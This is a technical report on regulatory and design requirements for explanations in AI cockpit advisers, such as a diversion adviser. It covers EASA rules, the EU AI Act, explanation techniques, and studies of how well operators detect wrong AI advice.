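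The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, goes further. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article mentions this danger particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, as a diversion adviser does.

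However, Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to the adviser. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, only a few other provisions apply to high-risk systems in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. Section B includes the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on civil aviation safety, but that entry appears to cover only unmanned aircraft. If so, a crewed airliner falls outside this part of the Act's high-risk category, and the two articles still do not apply directly.

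Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act affect aviation through Article 108, which amends the Basic Regulation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108 Amendments to Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, one amendment concerns Article 17 of the Basic Regulation, under which the European Commission adopts detailed airworthiness rules. When those rules concern AI systems that are safety components, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Articles 13 and 14, "shall be taken into account". The Commission must therefore consider these requirements when it writes aviation rules, and applicants must comply with the resulting rules.

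A duty to take requirements into account is weaker than a duty to copy them. The Commission could hardly leave out human oversight, but it can adapt the requirement to a cockpit, where a "stop" button may be the wrong way to intervene. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, supports this reading. According to its preamble, the laws in Section B should incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". For aviation, the Commission should also respect the sector's technical features and not interfere with its existing authorities and certification procedures. The company would therefore deal with EASA, not with a separate AI inspector.

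The Omnibus added the same "taken into account" clause to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation. It also changed the dates:

- Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026, so the Commission's duty already exists.
- The Act's requirements for high-risk systems in products listed in Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to the diversion adviser, so it does not have to satisfy them by the 2028 date. Its deadline will depend on when new aviation rules take effect.

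### Whether a diversion adviser is a safety component

The amended Basic Regulation refers only to AI systems that are "safety components", and the Omnibus rewrote the definition of that term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The preamble adds that a system intended solely to assist users, improve performance or provide convenience does not have a safety purpose.

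FOCUS would qualify easily, because its purpose is to help a startled pilot regain control. The company with the diversion adviser might try to describe its product as user assistance that saves time and gets passengers home sooner. Under the European Union's new wording, the provider determines the intended purpose, so this description would have some influence on whether the product qualifies.

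The test of what happens when the component fails is harder to avoid. If the adviser could send an aircraft towards an airport it lacked the fuel to reach, a failure would seem to endanger people. The company could reply that the crew would notice the mistake, but it would then be using the pilot's check to avoid requirements meant to make that check possible. CS 25.1302 would still apply in any case, because it covers installed crew equipment whether or not the AI Act would classify it as a safety component.

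### The claim that the Act bars large language models

The AI Act's prohibitions, in Article 5, concern practices such as social scoring, not types of model. The text therefore does not support one published claim that the Act bars large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from safety-critical systems.

An annex added by the Omnibus is even clearer evidence against the claim. It lists the types of high-risk system that outside bodies can apply to assess, which include generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models. Legislators would have had no reason to provide for assessing systems that the Act forbids. Aviation does not use these assessment bodies, but the annex still shows that a high-risk system can be generative.

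EASA has not excluded language models either. Its 2024 paper lists them among the technologies in EASA's AI roadmap, although the paper's own guidance covers only machine learning. EASA also listed them as an emerging technology to discuss at its Cologne conference in September 2026.

Requirement (c) of CS 25.1302 would be difficult to meet in practice because a language model might recommend a different airport when a pilot rewords the same question slightly. The applicant would have to prevent this or show that the model was still predictable enough for the task. A lack of such evidence could keep many language models off the flight deck for now, even though the rules do not ban them.

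### EASA's unfinished AI rules

In project RMT.0742, EASA is writing the aviation rules that the AI Act calls for. The project's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 of the concept paper, so the 2024 objectives are a good guide to what may become mandatory. EASA plans to create a general framework first and then change the rules for each aviation domain. It intends to amend several regulations, including those on initial airworthiness, air operations and aircrew. It also intends to revise the related certification specifications, which could mean changes to CS-25.

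The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the framework includes explainability, human oversight and the reduction of safety risks. The requirements vary with the system's level of authority and its effect on safety.

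EASA's slides from that month show that the agency moved overreliance from the ethics objectives to human factors, a change that matters for advisory systems. The move is sensible because a designer can reduce overreliance through the display and the crew's tasks, and can test the result with pilots.

The proposal does not yet bind anyone. Its consultation lasted three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each domain's regulations, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The second proposal matters more to the company because it would connect the framework to the rules for certifying an aircraft. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities lists the first proposal among its recent work but does not mention a second.

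The guidance is unfinished too. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap. In December 2026, EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still offered only the proposed version. An applicant then would do best to design for CS 25.1302 and Issue 02, and ask EASA early whether it intends to use anything from the newer draft.

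### The American rule and the industry standard

The American flight-deck rule, the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, has the same number as the European rule and nearly the same opening requirement. It is a federal regulation, so it binds certificate applicants in its own right. In *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the FAA said the rule was meant to reduce design-related crew errors and enable pilots to detect and manage the errors that still occur.

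The FAA's guidance, *AC 25.1302-1* (2013), is meant to harmonise with EASA's AMC 25.1302, and the FAA lists it as active. Much of the evidence about a diversion adviser's controls, displays and predictability should therefore be useful to both regulators. But the explainability objectives for Level 1B are EASA's own addition, and the AI Act's route through the Basic Regulation exists only in EU law. A manufacturer with an American certificate could still face further questions about explanations when it applied to EASA.

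Two standards bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, are trying to supply common technical methods through a joint group, G-34/WG-114. In March 2024 EASA described their standard as "under work" and said it would draw on progress in such standards to complete its own means of compliance. Common methods would help with explainability, because those EASA lists for engineers are only illustrative and apply mainly to image recognition. A diversion adviser works largely with numbers and categories, so a heat map of important pixels would be useless. The standard would have no legal force itself, but a regulator could accept it as a way to comply with a binding rule.

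### The texts compared

The table shows how each text applies to a Level 1B adviser installed in a large aeroplane.

| Text | Legal force | What it requires on explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 | Mandatory once EASA includes it in the project's certification basis | Clear information, predictable behaviour, and means to intervene and manage errors | Added in 2007; in use |
| AMC 25.1302 | One accepted way to comply; EASA can approve others | A qualified crew can know what the system is doing and why | In use |
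| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Indirect: the Commission must take them into account in aviation rules on AI safety components | Output that people can interpret and disregard; awareness of automation bias | Commission's duty under Article 108 applies since 27 July 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Non-binding, but EASA may refer to it in a certification project | Operational explainability from Level 1B upwards | Published in March 2024 |
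| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Extends the framework to Level 3 and more AI techniques | Comments closed on 12 August 2026; still a proposal in December |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal only | A general framework that includes explainability and human oversight | Published on 10 November 2025; comments unanswered in September 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | None until EASA and the Commission complete the rules | Would connect the general framework to each domain's regulations | Planned for 2026 |
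| US § 25.1302 and AC 25.1302-1 | The regulation is binding; the circular is guidance | Close counterparts of CS 25.1302 and its AMC | Issued in 2013; in use |
| SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 standard | Voluntary unless a regulator accepts it as a means of compliance | Expected to help complete EASA's means of compliance | In preparation in March 2024 |

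## Deriving explanation requirements from the pilot's task

EASA's concept paper sets eight objectives for the explanations that users need in operation, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-17 in Issue 02. They are not binding yet, and they are general enough to cover a maintenance engineer's tool as well as a cockpit adviser. Before a company can write them into a specification, it has to work out what they mean for each piece of advice its system gives a pilot. EASA leaves the choice of tools and processes to the developer, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out.

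### Six steps from an output to a requirement

One workable order starts with what the system presents to the crew and leaves the wording of the requirement until last.

1. List the outputs. Even a simple adviser can have several. Ternus (2024), in a master's thesis at DLR, worked on a pilot adviser that monitors the route and destination, gives updates and recommendations, and finds alternate airports. A weather update and a recommended airport need separate entries.
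2. Find the decision that each output serves. EASA already expects applicants to document the system's users, their goals and their main tasks. If an output serves no decision, the company should consider removing it before trying to explain it.
3. Ask how a wrong output could cause harm, by following the error from the screen to the pilot's action and on to the aircraft.
4. Identify what the pilot would need to notice the error. The most useful information is something the pilot can compare with an independent source, such as a gauge, a chart or a radio call.
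5. Set the content, the level of detail and the timing.
6. Write a requirement that names the output, the situation and the information, together with a result that would count as failure.

The third step needs a method, because designers tend to picture their system working. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, used two methods on HAIKU's assistant for control towers. They first drew an operations sequence diagram, which shows in order what the person and the AI each work out and do. They then considered failures of procedures, equipment, surroundings and people along that sequence. In one scenario, the connection between the AI and the controller's screen failed, so changes to the landing order no longer reached the controller. The team concluded that controllers must always be able to see the state of that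 connection, a requirement that designers would miss if they asked only how the AI chose the order.

Designers often work from a shorter list. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) repeats four questions from earlier research: whether the system needs to be explainable, who will use it, when the explanation should appear and what it should contain. These questions are sensible but omit the third and fourth steps, so a team could answer all four questions and still produce an explanation that would never expose a dangerous error.

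### EASA's eight objectives as a checklist

The objectives fit around these steps. The last column shows where each one applies.

| Objective | Subject | What the applicant should do | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Need | Characterise the need for explanation of each output that matters to a task | 1–3 |
| EXP-11 | Clarity | Present explanations in a clear, unambiguous form | 5 |
| EXP-12 | Relevance | Define explanations that let users judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | 4–5 |
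| EXP-13 | Level of abstraction | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system | 5 |
| EXP-14 | Customisation | Let users adjust the detail, if the system can be customised | 5 |
| EXP-15 | Timing | Define when explanations are available, given the urgency, the user's needs and the effect on the operation | 5 |
| EXP-16 | Explanation on request | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail | 5 |
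| EXP-17 | Validity | Ensure that the explanation specified for each relevant output is valid | 6 |

EASA suggests ways to meet EXP-11 to EXP-16 but none for EXP-10 or EXP-17, so the applicant has to decide without much help which outputs need explaining and how to prove that the explanations are true. EXP-18 and EXP-19 concern monitoring operating limits and confidence in service.

"None" can be a reasonable answer to EXP-10. For example, a pilot needs no explanation for an airport's elevation when it is read from a certified database, but does need one for the airport's place in a ranking.

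EASA's test for EXP-11 is whether users perceive the explanation correctly, understand it in the context of their task, and can use it to do what they intend. A label such as "WX 0900" could fail the second part because one pilot might read it as the time of the weather report and another as a visibility of 900 metres.

EXP-12 matters most for safety. EASA considers an explanation relevant only if the pilot can use it to assess whether the advice is appropriate, so a sentence that merely endorses the advice doesn't qualify.

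### Six kinds of content

EASA lists six kinds of information that an explanation might contain. The diversion examples here are illustrations:

- The goal of the advice, such as the fewest missed connections.
- The assumptions and context of its training, such as the kinds of airport it learned from.
- Its usual way of reasoning, which can mean the logic of the inference, or the steps and the weight of each factor.
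- The elements of the situation that it took into account, such as the wind.
- Its strategy, meaning any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. It may have accepted less fuel on arrival in return for a maintenance contract.
- The sources of its data. EASA gives the example of two pilots who need to know that they are using the same source of weather information, because sources can differ in their values and reliability.

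Each kind of content can expose a different error. A pilot who knows the goal can see that the adviser has answered the wrong question, but can't tell from the goal that the fuel figure is old. The list is therefore useful as a prompt for the fourth step, but not as a template for the screen, because a page with all six kinds for every airport would take too long to read. EASA offers the six kinds only as a first set of examples.

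### The level of detail

EASA uses "level of abstraction" to mean how much detail an explanation gives. A detailed explanation may give the user the best understanding but take a lot of mental effort, while a very brief one may leave the user unsure what the system has done. EASA wants shorter explanations when time is critical and accepts more detailed ones when workload is low. It also expects experienced users to need less detail than novices.

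Where the safety case relies on the pilot checking the system's advice, the information needed for that check should stay on the screen however much the pilot trusts the system. The amount of other information can reasonably vary with trust. EASA observes that people who trust a system may be content with less detail, and that people with little trust may ask for more. That is probably true, but a designer who reduces all detail as trust grows will give the least information to the pilots who are most likely to accept wrong advice.

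The same limit should apply to customisation under EXP-14. EASA describes three approaches: the designer sets a default, users choose a level in advance, or the system adapts to the situation within limits fixed in the design. Nobody should be able to hide a warning that the data are old, though an airline captain might reasonably hide the weights of the factors.

### Before, during and after an action

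Some explanation belongs in training. Pilots who have learned how a system works can use that knowledge in flight to work out the reasons for its behaviour themselves, which EASA calls "latent explainability". Pilots should also learn beforehand how their airline has customised the system. For example, a pilot who changes employer needs to know if the new airline gives more or less weight to its own maintenance bases than the old one did.

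During the operation, EASA's reasons for choosing a moment are mostly practical:

- Before an action, if its outcome affects the conduct of the flight. A system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. Early information also helps to avoid startling them.
- During an action, for strategic information with long-term effects. Information about short-term tactical steps should come earlier, because the crew has to know about those steps before they take effect.
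- Afterwards, if the crew could not have used the explanation at the time, if a pilot asks for it, or if the designer has another good reason to delay it. A later explanation can also bring the crew's picture of the situation up to date.

A diversion adviser takes no action itself, so the crew needs its explanation by the time they choose an airport. If the explanation arrives after they have turned towards the wrong one, they have already wasted fuel.

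EXP-16 lets pilots request more information, but they have to think to ask. A pilot who sees nothing odd about a ranking has no reason to open the details. The system must therefore automatically show anything that should make the pilot suspicious, and it can keep the other details behind a button.

### A constructed example: three airports and an old weather report

The airports, figures and formula in this example are invented, and a real adviser would consider many more factors. An airliner has 4,000 kg of fuel on board when its destination closes. The adviser scores three airports from 0 to 100 on fuel (F), weather (W) and runway length (R), and combines the scores:

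Total = 0.4F + 0.4W + 0.2R

F is 0 if the aircraft would arrive with its final reserve of 1,200 kg, and 100 if it would arrive with 3,200 kg or more. W is 100 with no crosswind and 0 at the aircraft's limit of 30 knots. R is 0 for a runway of 1,800 metres, the minimum this aircraft needs, and 100 for 3,000 metres or more. Each score changes linearly between these values.

| Airport | Fuel on arrival (F) | Crosswind (W) | Age of weather report | Runway (R) | Total |
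|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden | 2,800 kg (80) | 6 knots (80) | 70 minutes | 2,700 m (75) | 79 |
| Brook | 2,400 kg (60) | 9 knots (70) | 10 minutes | 3,000 m (100) | 72 |
| Calder | 2,200 kg (50) | 12 knots (60) | 15 minutes | 2,400 m (50) | 54 |
| Arden, with the current report | 2,800 kg (80) | 27 knots (10) | 2 minutes | 2,700 m (75) | 51 |

The adviser recommends Arden. The airports issue reports every half hour, but the last two from Arden never reached the aircraft. With Arden's current report, the order would be Brook, Calder, Arden.

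Twenty-seven knots is still within the aircraft's limit, so a simple check against the limit would not remove Arden from the list. But if the crosswind rises by more than three knots before the aircraft arrives, the crew can't land there. If the flight from Arden to Brook burns 1,700 kg, the crew would reach Brook with 1,100 kg, less than the final reserve.

To decide what the crew needs to see, the company can calculate how large an error would change the recommendation. Arden leads Brook by 7 points. Weather has a weight of 0.4, so W must fall by 7 ÷ 0.4 = 17.5 points to cancel the lead. That corresponds to a crosswind increase of 5.25 knots, so Arden loses first place when the crosswind passes 11.25 knots. By the same method, Arden's runway would have to be 420 metres shorter, or its fuel on arrival 350 kg lower, for the lead to disappear. Near a storm, the wind can easily change by five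 knots in 70 minutes, but a runway seldom loses 420 metres without a notice to pilots. The page should therefore always show the age of the weather report, and the runway length can go in the details.

The age alone is not quite enough, because a pilot who sees "70 minutes" still has to guess whether it matters. If the page also shows that Arden ranks first only up to a crosswind of 11 knots, the pilot can settle the question by asking for the current wind over the radio.

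Fuel raises a different problem. If a leak has made the starting figure 800 kg too high, the estimate of fuel remaining on arrival is 800 kg too high for all three airports, and their order stays the same. No explanation of why Arden ranks above Brook would reveal the error. The crew needs to see the starting figure and compare it with the gauge.

Before writing any explanation requirements, the company should make the adviser request a new report automatically when the old one expires. The requirements below cover flights on which no new report arrives and the other errors just described.

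| Requirement | Objectives | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ranking shows the age of each weather report and marks any report older than 40 minutes. | EXP-11, 12, 15 | The ages and marks are correct in every bench test. All 20 test pilots, without a warning about the fault, identify the old report before they choose an airport. |
| 2. The page states the crosswind up to which the first airport keeps its place. | EXP-12, 13, 17 | Engineers rerun the ranking at the stated whole number of knots and one knot above it. First place changes only in the second run, in every test case. |
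| 3. The page shows the fuel on board from which the adviser started. | EXP-12 | The figure matches the calculation in every bench test. All 20 pilots report a planted difference of 800 kg from the gauge before they choose. |
| 4. One action opens an airport's inputs, sources and weights without hiding the ranking. | EXP-14, 16 | All values match the adviser's log. Every pilot finds a requested value within 10 seconds. |
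| 5. When new data change the order, a line names the airport that moved and gives the reason. | EXP-15, 17 | In 100 replayed changes, the correct line appears within 5 seconds and stays until a pilot clears it. |

A company would have to justify these thresholds to EASA. A trial with 20 pilots can expose a poor display, but it can't establish the detection rate that a demanding safety case might assume. If all 20 pilots notice the old report, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim that crews catch 99 in 100 such errors, the company would need 299 independent trials without a miss.

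The second requirement is also a test of validity. In this example the formula is known, so engineers can check the statement about the crosswind exactly. With a neural network, the explanation may come from a separate method that only approximates the model. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect how the system reached its decision. Kirwan doubts that operational explanations can ever be completely trustworthy and recommends giving pilots a safety overview that no AI has filtered. Engineers can still rerun the model with changed inputs, which would at least catch explanations that make false predictions. These tests have to include cases where several inputs change together, because the 11-knot figure holds only while Arden's other values and those of the alternatives stay the same.

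### The HAIKU requirements and their trials

A company that derives its own requirements can easily miss a whole subject, such as what happens when the adviser interrupts another alarm. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* offers a much broader list for checking. It contains 165 requirements by Kirwan's count, although the numbers given for its categories add up to 167, and 51 of them are shared with EASA's guidance. They fall into eight areas:

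- human-centred design
- roles and responsibilities
- sense-making
- communication
- teamworking
- errors and failure management
- competencies and training
- organisational readiness

Sense-making is the largest area and includes 13 requirements on explainability. Kirwan phrases the requirements as questions, such as whether users take part in identifying hazards and whether they have a mental model of how the AI performs each task. The set is wider than EASA's because HAIKU also aimed to help designers with matters such as staffing and wellbeing.

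Between December 2023 and January 2025, the HAIKU project applied the set to FOCUS, COMBI and the tower assistant. A review typically took a full day with the design team. In the procedure Kirwan and colleagues describe for an earlier version with 160 questions, a human factors specialist leads the review, and the designer, an AI developer and at least one operational user take part. For each question, the team decides that the design meets the requirement, that the design has to change, or that the question is irrelevant or premature.

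The FOCUS review raised 27 issues for further design work or testing. The team reconsidered how the display shows whether the support is on or off, how a pilot can keep a strategic overview during the emergency, and whether FOCUS might interfere with other alerts. For COMBI, the team found the questions on roles and sense-making particularly useful. Many questions in the last two areas had no answer yet for FOCUS because the prototype was too early in its development.

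These trials are good evidence that a day of structured questions can uncover matters a design team has not settled, but much weaker evidence for this particular set of questions. No comparable team spent a day with EASA's objectives alone, or with an ordinary design review, so the 27 issues may have come more from the day's attention than from the specific questions. Kirwan's judgement that the method is useful rests on the opinions of design teams in the same project. A count of issues is also a poor measure of safety unless someone rates their severity. The reviews did not measure whether pilots caught more wrong advice after the design changes, which is the result a certification authority would care about most.

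### How requirements go wrong

The tower assistant's review also shows what can happen when a question has no pass criterion. The team answered "yes" when asked whether the screen presented all the required information without clutter, but added that users had found some levels of explanation unclear. It also answered "yes" when asked whether controllers could tell that an alert had been resolved, though it recorded that some participants in the first simulation had missed the arrows that were supposed to show this. The arrows may well have improved later, but with a criterion such as "every controller notices the change within five seconds", the second answer would have been "no".

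The requirement "The system shall be explainable" has the same fault, even more clearly. Nobody can describe a test result that would count as failure. Two reviewers can look at the same screen and disagree about whether the system meets the requirement, and the company can declare success with whatever it has already built. According to AVweb, Kairós Aeroespacial says it intends crews to be able to trace FOR-DEC AI's reasoning. That is a reasonable aim for a product, but a test engineer would need to know which reasoning, for which decision, and how quickly.

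Some teams respond to a vague requirement by displaying everything. In the constructed example, each of the three airports has three factors, and each factor has a value, a score, a source and an age. With the three weights, that makes 39 items. The first three requirements need only five: three ages, one crosswind figure and one fuel figure. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues warn that excessive or irrelevant information can overwhelm users and make them uncertain. A reviewer who checks only whether the information is present will miss excessive information. In a simulator, this fault would appear as longer decision times, less attention to the flight instruments, and pilots overlooking the old report even though its age is on the screen.

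A company might also require that 90% of pilots rate the explanation as helpful. The fault in this requirement is harder to see because the pilots may like the result. In a study that Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues cite, participants trusted an AI more when they perceived it as more explainable, whatever method of explanation it used. They also performed slightly better, so such ratings have some value. But a fluent explanation of a wrong ranking could earn both high ratings and more trust. The company can see the fault only if it includes wrong advice in the test and compares the pilots' ratings with the number of errors they caught.

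## Choosing the form of the explanation

Once a company knows what pilots must be able to notice, it has to decide how to present that information. The age of a weather report could appear as a number, a coloured cell, a sentence or the answer to a spoken question. Some forms are quicker to use than others, and some make wrong advice more persuasive. The company also has to decide whether its system should recommend an airport at all.

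### The agent transparency model

A common starting point is *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory. It sorts what a user needs to know about an intelligent system into three levels, adapted from the three parts of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. The right-hand column applies the model to Arden, the recommended airport in the constructed diversion example.

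| Level | Information about the system | On the diversion page |
|---|---|---|
| 1: what it is doing | Its state, goal and proposed action | "Arden recommended", with a dashed route on the map that becomes solid when the crew accepts it |
| 2: why | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Ahead of Brook on fuel and wind. Ranks first up to 11 knots of crosswind." |
| 3: what it expects | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | "Fuel on landing: 2,600 to 3,000 kg. Final reserve: 1,200 kg." |

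The levels don't have to appear together. Chen and colleagues suggest that a user who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. That could suit a system whose reliability the manufacturer has proved separately. It would be risky for the diversion adviser, because the recommendation and the forecast of a safe landing at Arden both depend on an old weather report, and both would look sound without level 2 information.

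EASA advises fitting the detail of an explanation to the situation. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), a design framework from outside aviation, similarly calls for more explanation during planning and when the situation is uncertain.

More information can also make a display worse. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants guided a simulated convoy of robotic vehicles while software recommended route changes. When the software added a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", participants accepted its advice less complacently and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", the benefit disappeared. Chen and colleagues suspect that participants found the time ambiguous, because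 it could be read as the age of the report or as the time until the convoy reached the fog.

This was a military simulation without airline pilots, but it suggests that pilots could misread "70 minutes" beside Arden. "Weather report expired 30 minutes ago" would be harder to misread.

Chen and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on the best way to display uncertainty, but they advise designers to consider ranges instead of numerical probabilities, and to prefer graphics when users have to compare uncertainties. A bar showing the likely fuel on landing against the final reserve would follow this advice.

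### What a pilot can do with each technique

The transparency model helps a designer decide what to include, but it doesn't supply the reasons at level 2. Several techniques can supply them, and the Arden example shows how differently they work. In that example, an old report of a 6-knot crosswind put Arden 7 points ahead of Brook, when the actual crosswind was 27 knots.

Factor weights, also called feature attributions, divide an output among its inputs. Arden's lead over Brook consists of 8 points for fuel and 4 for weather, minus 5 for its shorter runway. This sum is exact because the adviser uses a simple formula. In a model whose factors interact, a factor's effect depends on which others are already present. The widely used SHAP method therefore averages each factor's effect over the possible orders in which the factors can be added.

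A pilot can use factor weights to spot a consideration that should not matter, such as a maintenance contract during a medical emergency. The weights are less useful for finding bad data. A pilot who checked only the largest contribution to Arden's lead over Brook would check the fuel, find it correct and accept the airport, but the error was in the weather figure, which contributed half as much. The contributions also depend on the comparison. Arden's runway contributes nothing when Arden is compared with the average of all three airports instead of with Brook, so the page has to show which comparison it uses.

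A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. If a landing aid misidentified a parallel taxiway as the runway in a camera image, the map might show the pilot the error, but not its cause. On final approach, a simple outline around the detected runway would show the same error faster. Saliency maps are therefore more useful to engineers, who can study many of them on the ground.

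A counterfactual describes a change in the inputs that would change the output. An example is "Arden ranks first up to 11 knots of crosswind." Of all these techniques, it gives the pilot the most direct check, because the pilot only has to compare two numbers. However, a counterfactual usually varies one input at a time, so it can miss combined effects. Arden might still rank first if its crosswind were 3 knots higher or its fuel on arrival 200 kg lower, but lose 8 points and fall behind Brook if both changed.

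Some counterfactuals, such as a longer runway, are useless because nobody could bring them about. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) restricted their search to valid values and had the software report when it found no valid counterfactual. They also offered a what-if tool that lets users change the inputs themselves. In a cockpit, such a tool could handle the combined change in wind and fuel, but only if a pilot thought to try that combination and had time to enter the values.

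A display of constraints and trade-offs shows the problem regardless of how the software reasoned about it. Chen and colleagues describe a fuel display made of small blocks. The display colours the blocks each plan would consume, marks the refuelling limit with a red line, and turns any projected use below that line red. A diversion page could show a column of these blocks for each airport.

*Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) describes how a fuel shortage led to the crash of Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378. The landing gear did not fully retract after take-off from Crete, so the aircraft burned more fuel than normal. The captain tried to reach Vienna instead of landing at nearby Zagreb, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway. A constraint display showing fuel as a column of blocks might have made the danger obvious, but only if the software had allowed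 for the extra fuel consumption.

### Plausible explanations that are false

Because the method that explains a learned model may only approximate it, an explanation can be false even when all the data are correct.

Suppose an adviser has learned from an airline's past diversions to favour airports where the airline has a maintenance contract. These contracts and long runways nearly always occur together, so an explanation method could easily attribute the ranking to runway length. "Calder: long runway" would look sensible to the crew, and they would have no sign that the ranking depended on the contract.

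A language model makes this problem worse because it can write a convincing reason for almost any recommendation. It produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, so when a pilot asks why it chose Calder, it generates a reason that fits the question and the conversation so far. That reason may not match the computation behind the choice, even if the same model made the choice a moment earlier.

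Developers can reduce the risk by having the language model report the output of an explanation tool. In the system that Nguyen and colleagues built, a language model identifies what the user wants to know, runs a suitable tool such as SHAP and summarises the result. The tool may still describe the detector badly, or the language model may misreport its output. Engineers have to test for both errors, and can start on the second by comparing every number and factor in the text with the tool's output.

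To test whether an explanation describes the model accurately, engineers change the inputs and rerun the model. For Calder, they would first shorten the runway in the data and keep the contract. If Calder's lead stayed the same, runway length could not be the reason for it. They would then restore the runway and remove the contract. If Calder dropped to third place, the contract would be the influence that the explanation left out. Both runs matter because an explanation can name a real influence and omit a stronger one.

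Nguyen and colleagues used a more systematic version for factor weights. They ranked the factors by the size of their SHAP values and replaced the top one, then the top two, and so on up to five, with values drawn from the training data. Each time they measured how far the model's probability for its original answer fell:

Drop for k factors = original probability − average probability after replacing the top k factors

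The final score is the average of the five drops. If the factors in the explanation are the ones that matter, replacing them should lower the probability substantially. But a fragile model might change its answer whichever factors the engineers replaced, so they should also replace randomly chosen factors and check that the drop is smaller.

When engineers replace input values, they have to change linked inputs together. If they change an airport's distance but not the flight time, they create a flight that could not exist, and the model's response to it proves little. Engineers can also check a saliency map by replacing the model's learned weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the model learned.

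A company can avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read. The National Academies contrast opaque models with "white-box" ones, whose structure shows which variables influenced a prediction. They also describe a drawback of early readable systems such as MYCIN, a rule-based AI system whose explanations traced the rules it had applied. These traces helped people understand the system but poorly matched what people want from an explanation, and critics have called the longest ones "soliloquies". Someone would still need to choose the few facts that a readable diversion adviser should show on the screen. Even so, a company that prefers an opaque model should have to show that the model's advice is better by enough to justify the harder job of validating its explanations.

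### Conversation compared with a dashboard

In a conversation, users can ask for exactly what they want to know, but the fluent answers may be too easy to accept. In August 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on this trade-off, using software that detects cyberattacks on drones.

Fifty-seven people with experience of AI or machine learning took part, divided evenly among three groups. Everyone audited the same 20 alerts after the event, and the software's verdict was wrong on six of them. One group saw only the verdict. Another could also open a dashboard with factor weights, counterfactuals and a what-if tool. The third could question a chatbot that drew on the same tools. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using their interface.

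| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Decided correctly | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

With either kind of explanation, people made more correct decisions overall but were much less likely to reject wrong verdicts. The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a person who accepted every verdict would have been right on 14 of the 20 alerts (70%), and the chatbot group barely did better. That group still rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs.

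The significance tests compared all three groups at once, so they do not establish that the chatbot was worse than the dashboard. The result also applies only loosely to pilots. Nguyen and colleagues required participants to know about AI but not to have flown drones, and nobody had to control an aircraft while reading the answers. Airline pilots know far more about diversions than these participants probably knew about attacks on drone networks, which might help them resist a bad answer. But they would have less time to check it, and a spoken conversation would compete with the radio and the other pilot for their attention. A company that wants a spoken adviser should at least compare it with a silent display, using some wrong advice in both.

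### How controllers judged two agents

An explanation is easier to check when it uses objects that the user already works with. Project Bluebird, run by the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tried this with air traffic controllers. It develops software agents that issue clearances, such as instructions to change level or heading. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports preliminary findings on two of these agents. Hawk follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while Falcon uses optimisation to plan for many aircraft together.

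The controllers watched both agents manage a simulated sector and commented aloud. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the "relevant" traffic, the other aircraft that restricted what the agent could safely do with it. Falcon's display also drew its planned routes. Because both agents use the relevant aircraft in their own calculations, the marks probably show accurately what the agent considered, which an explanation written afterwards might not do.

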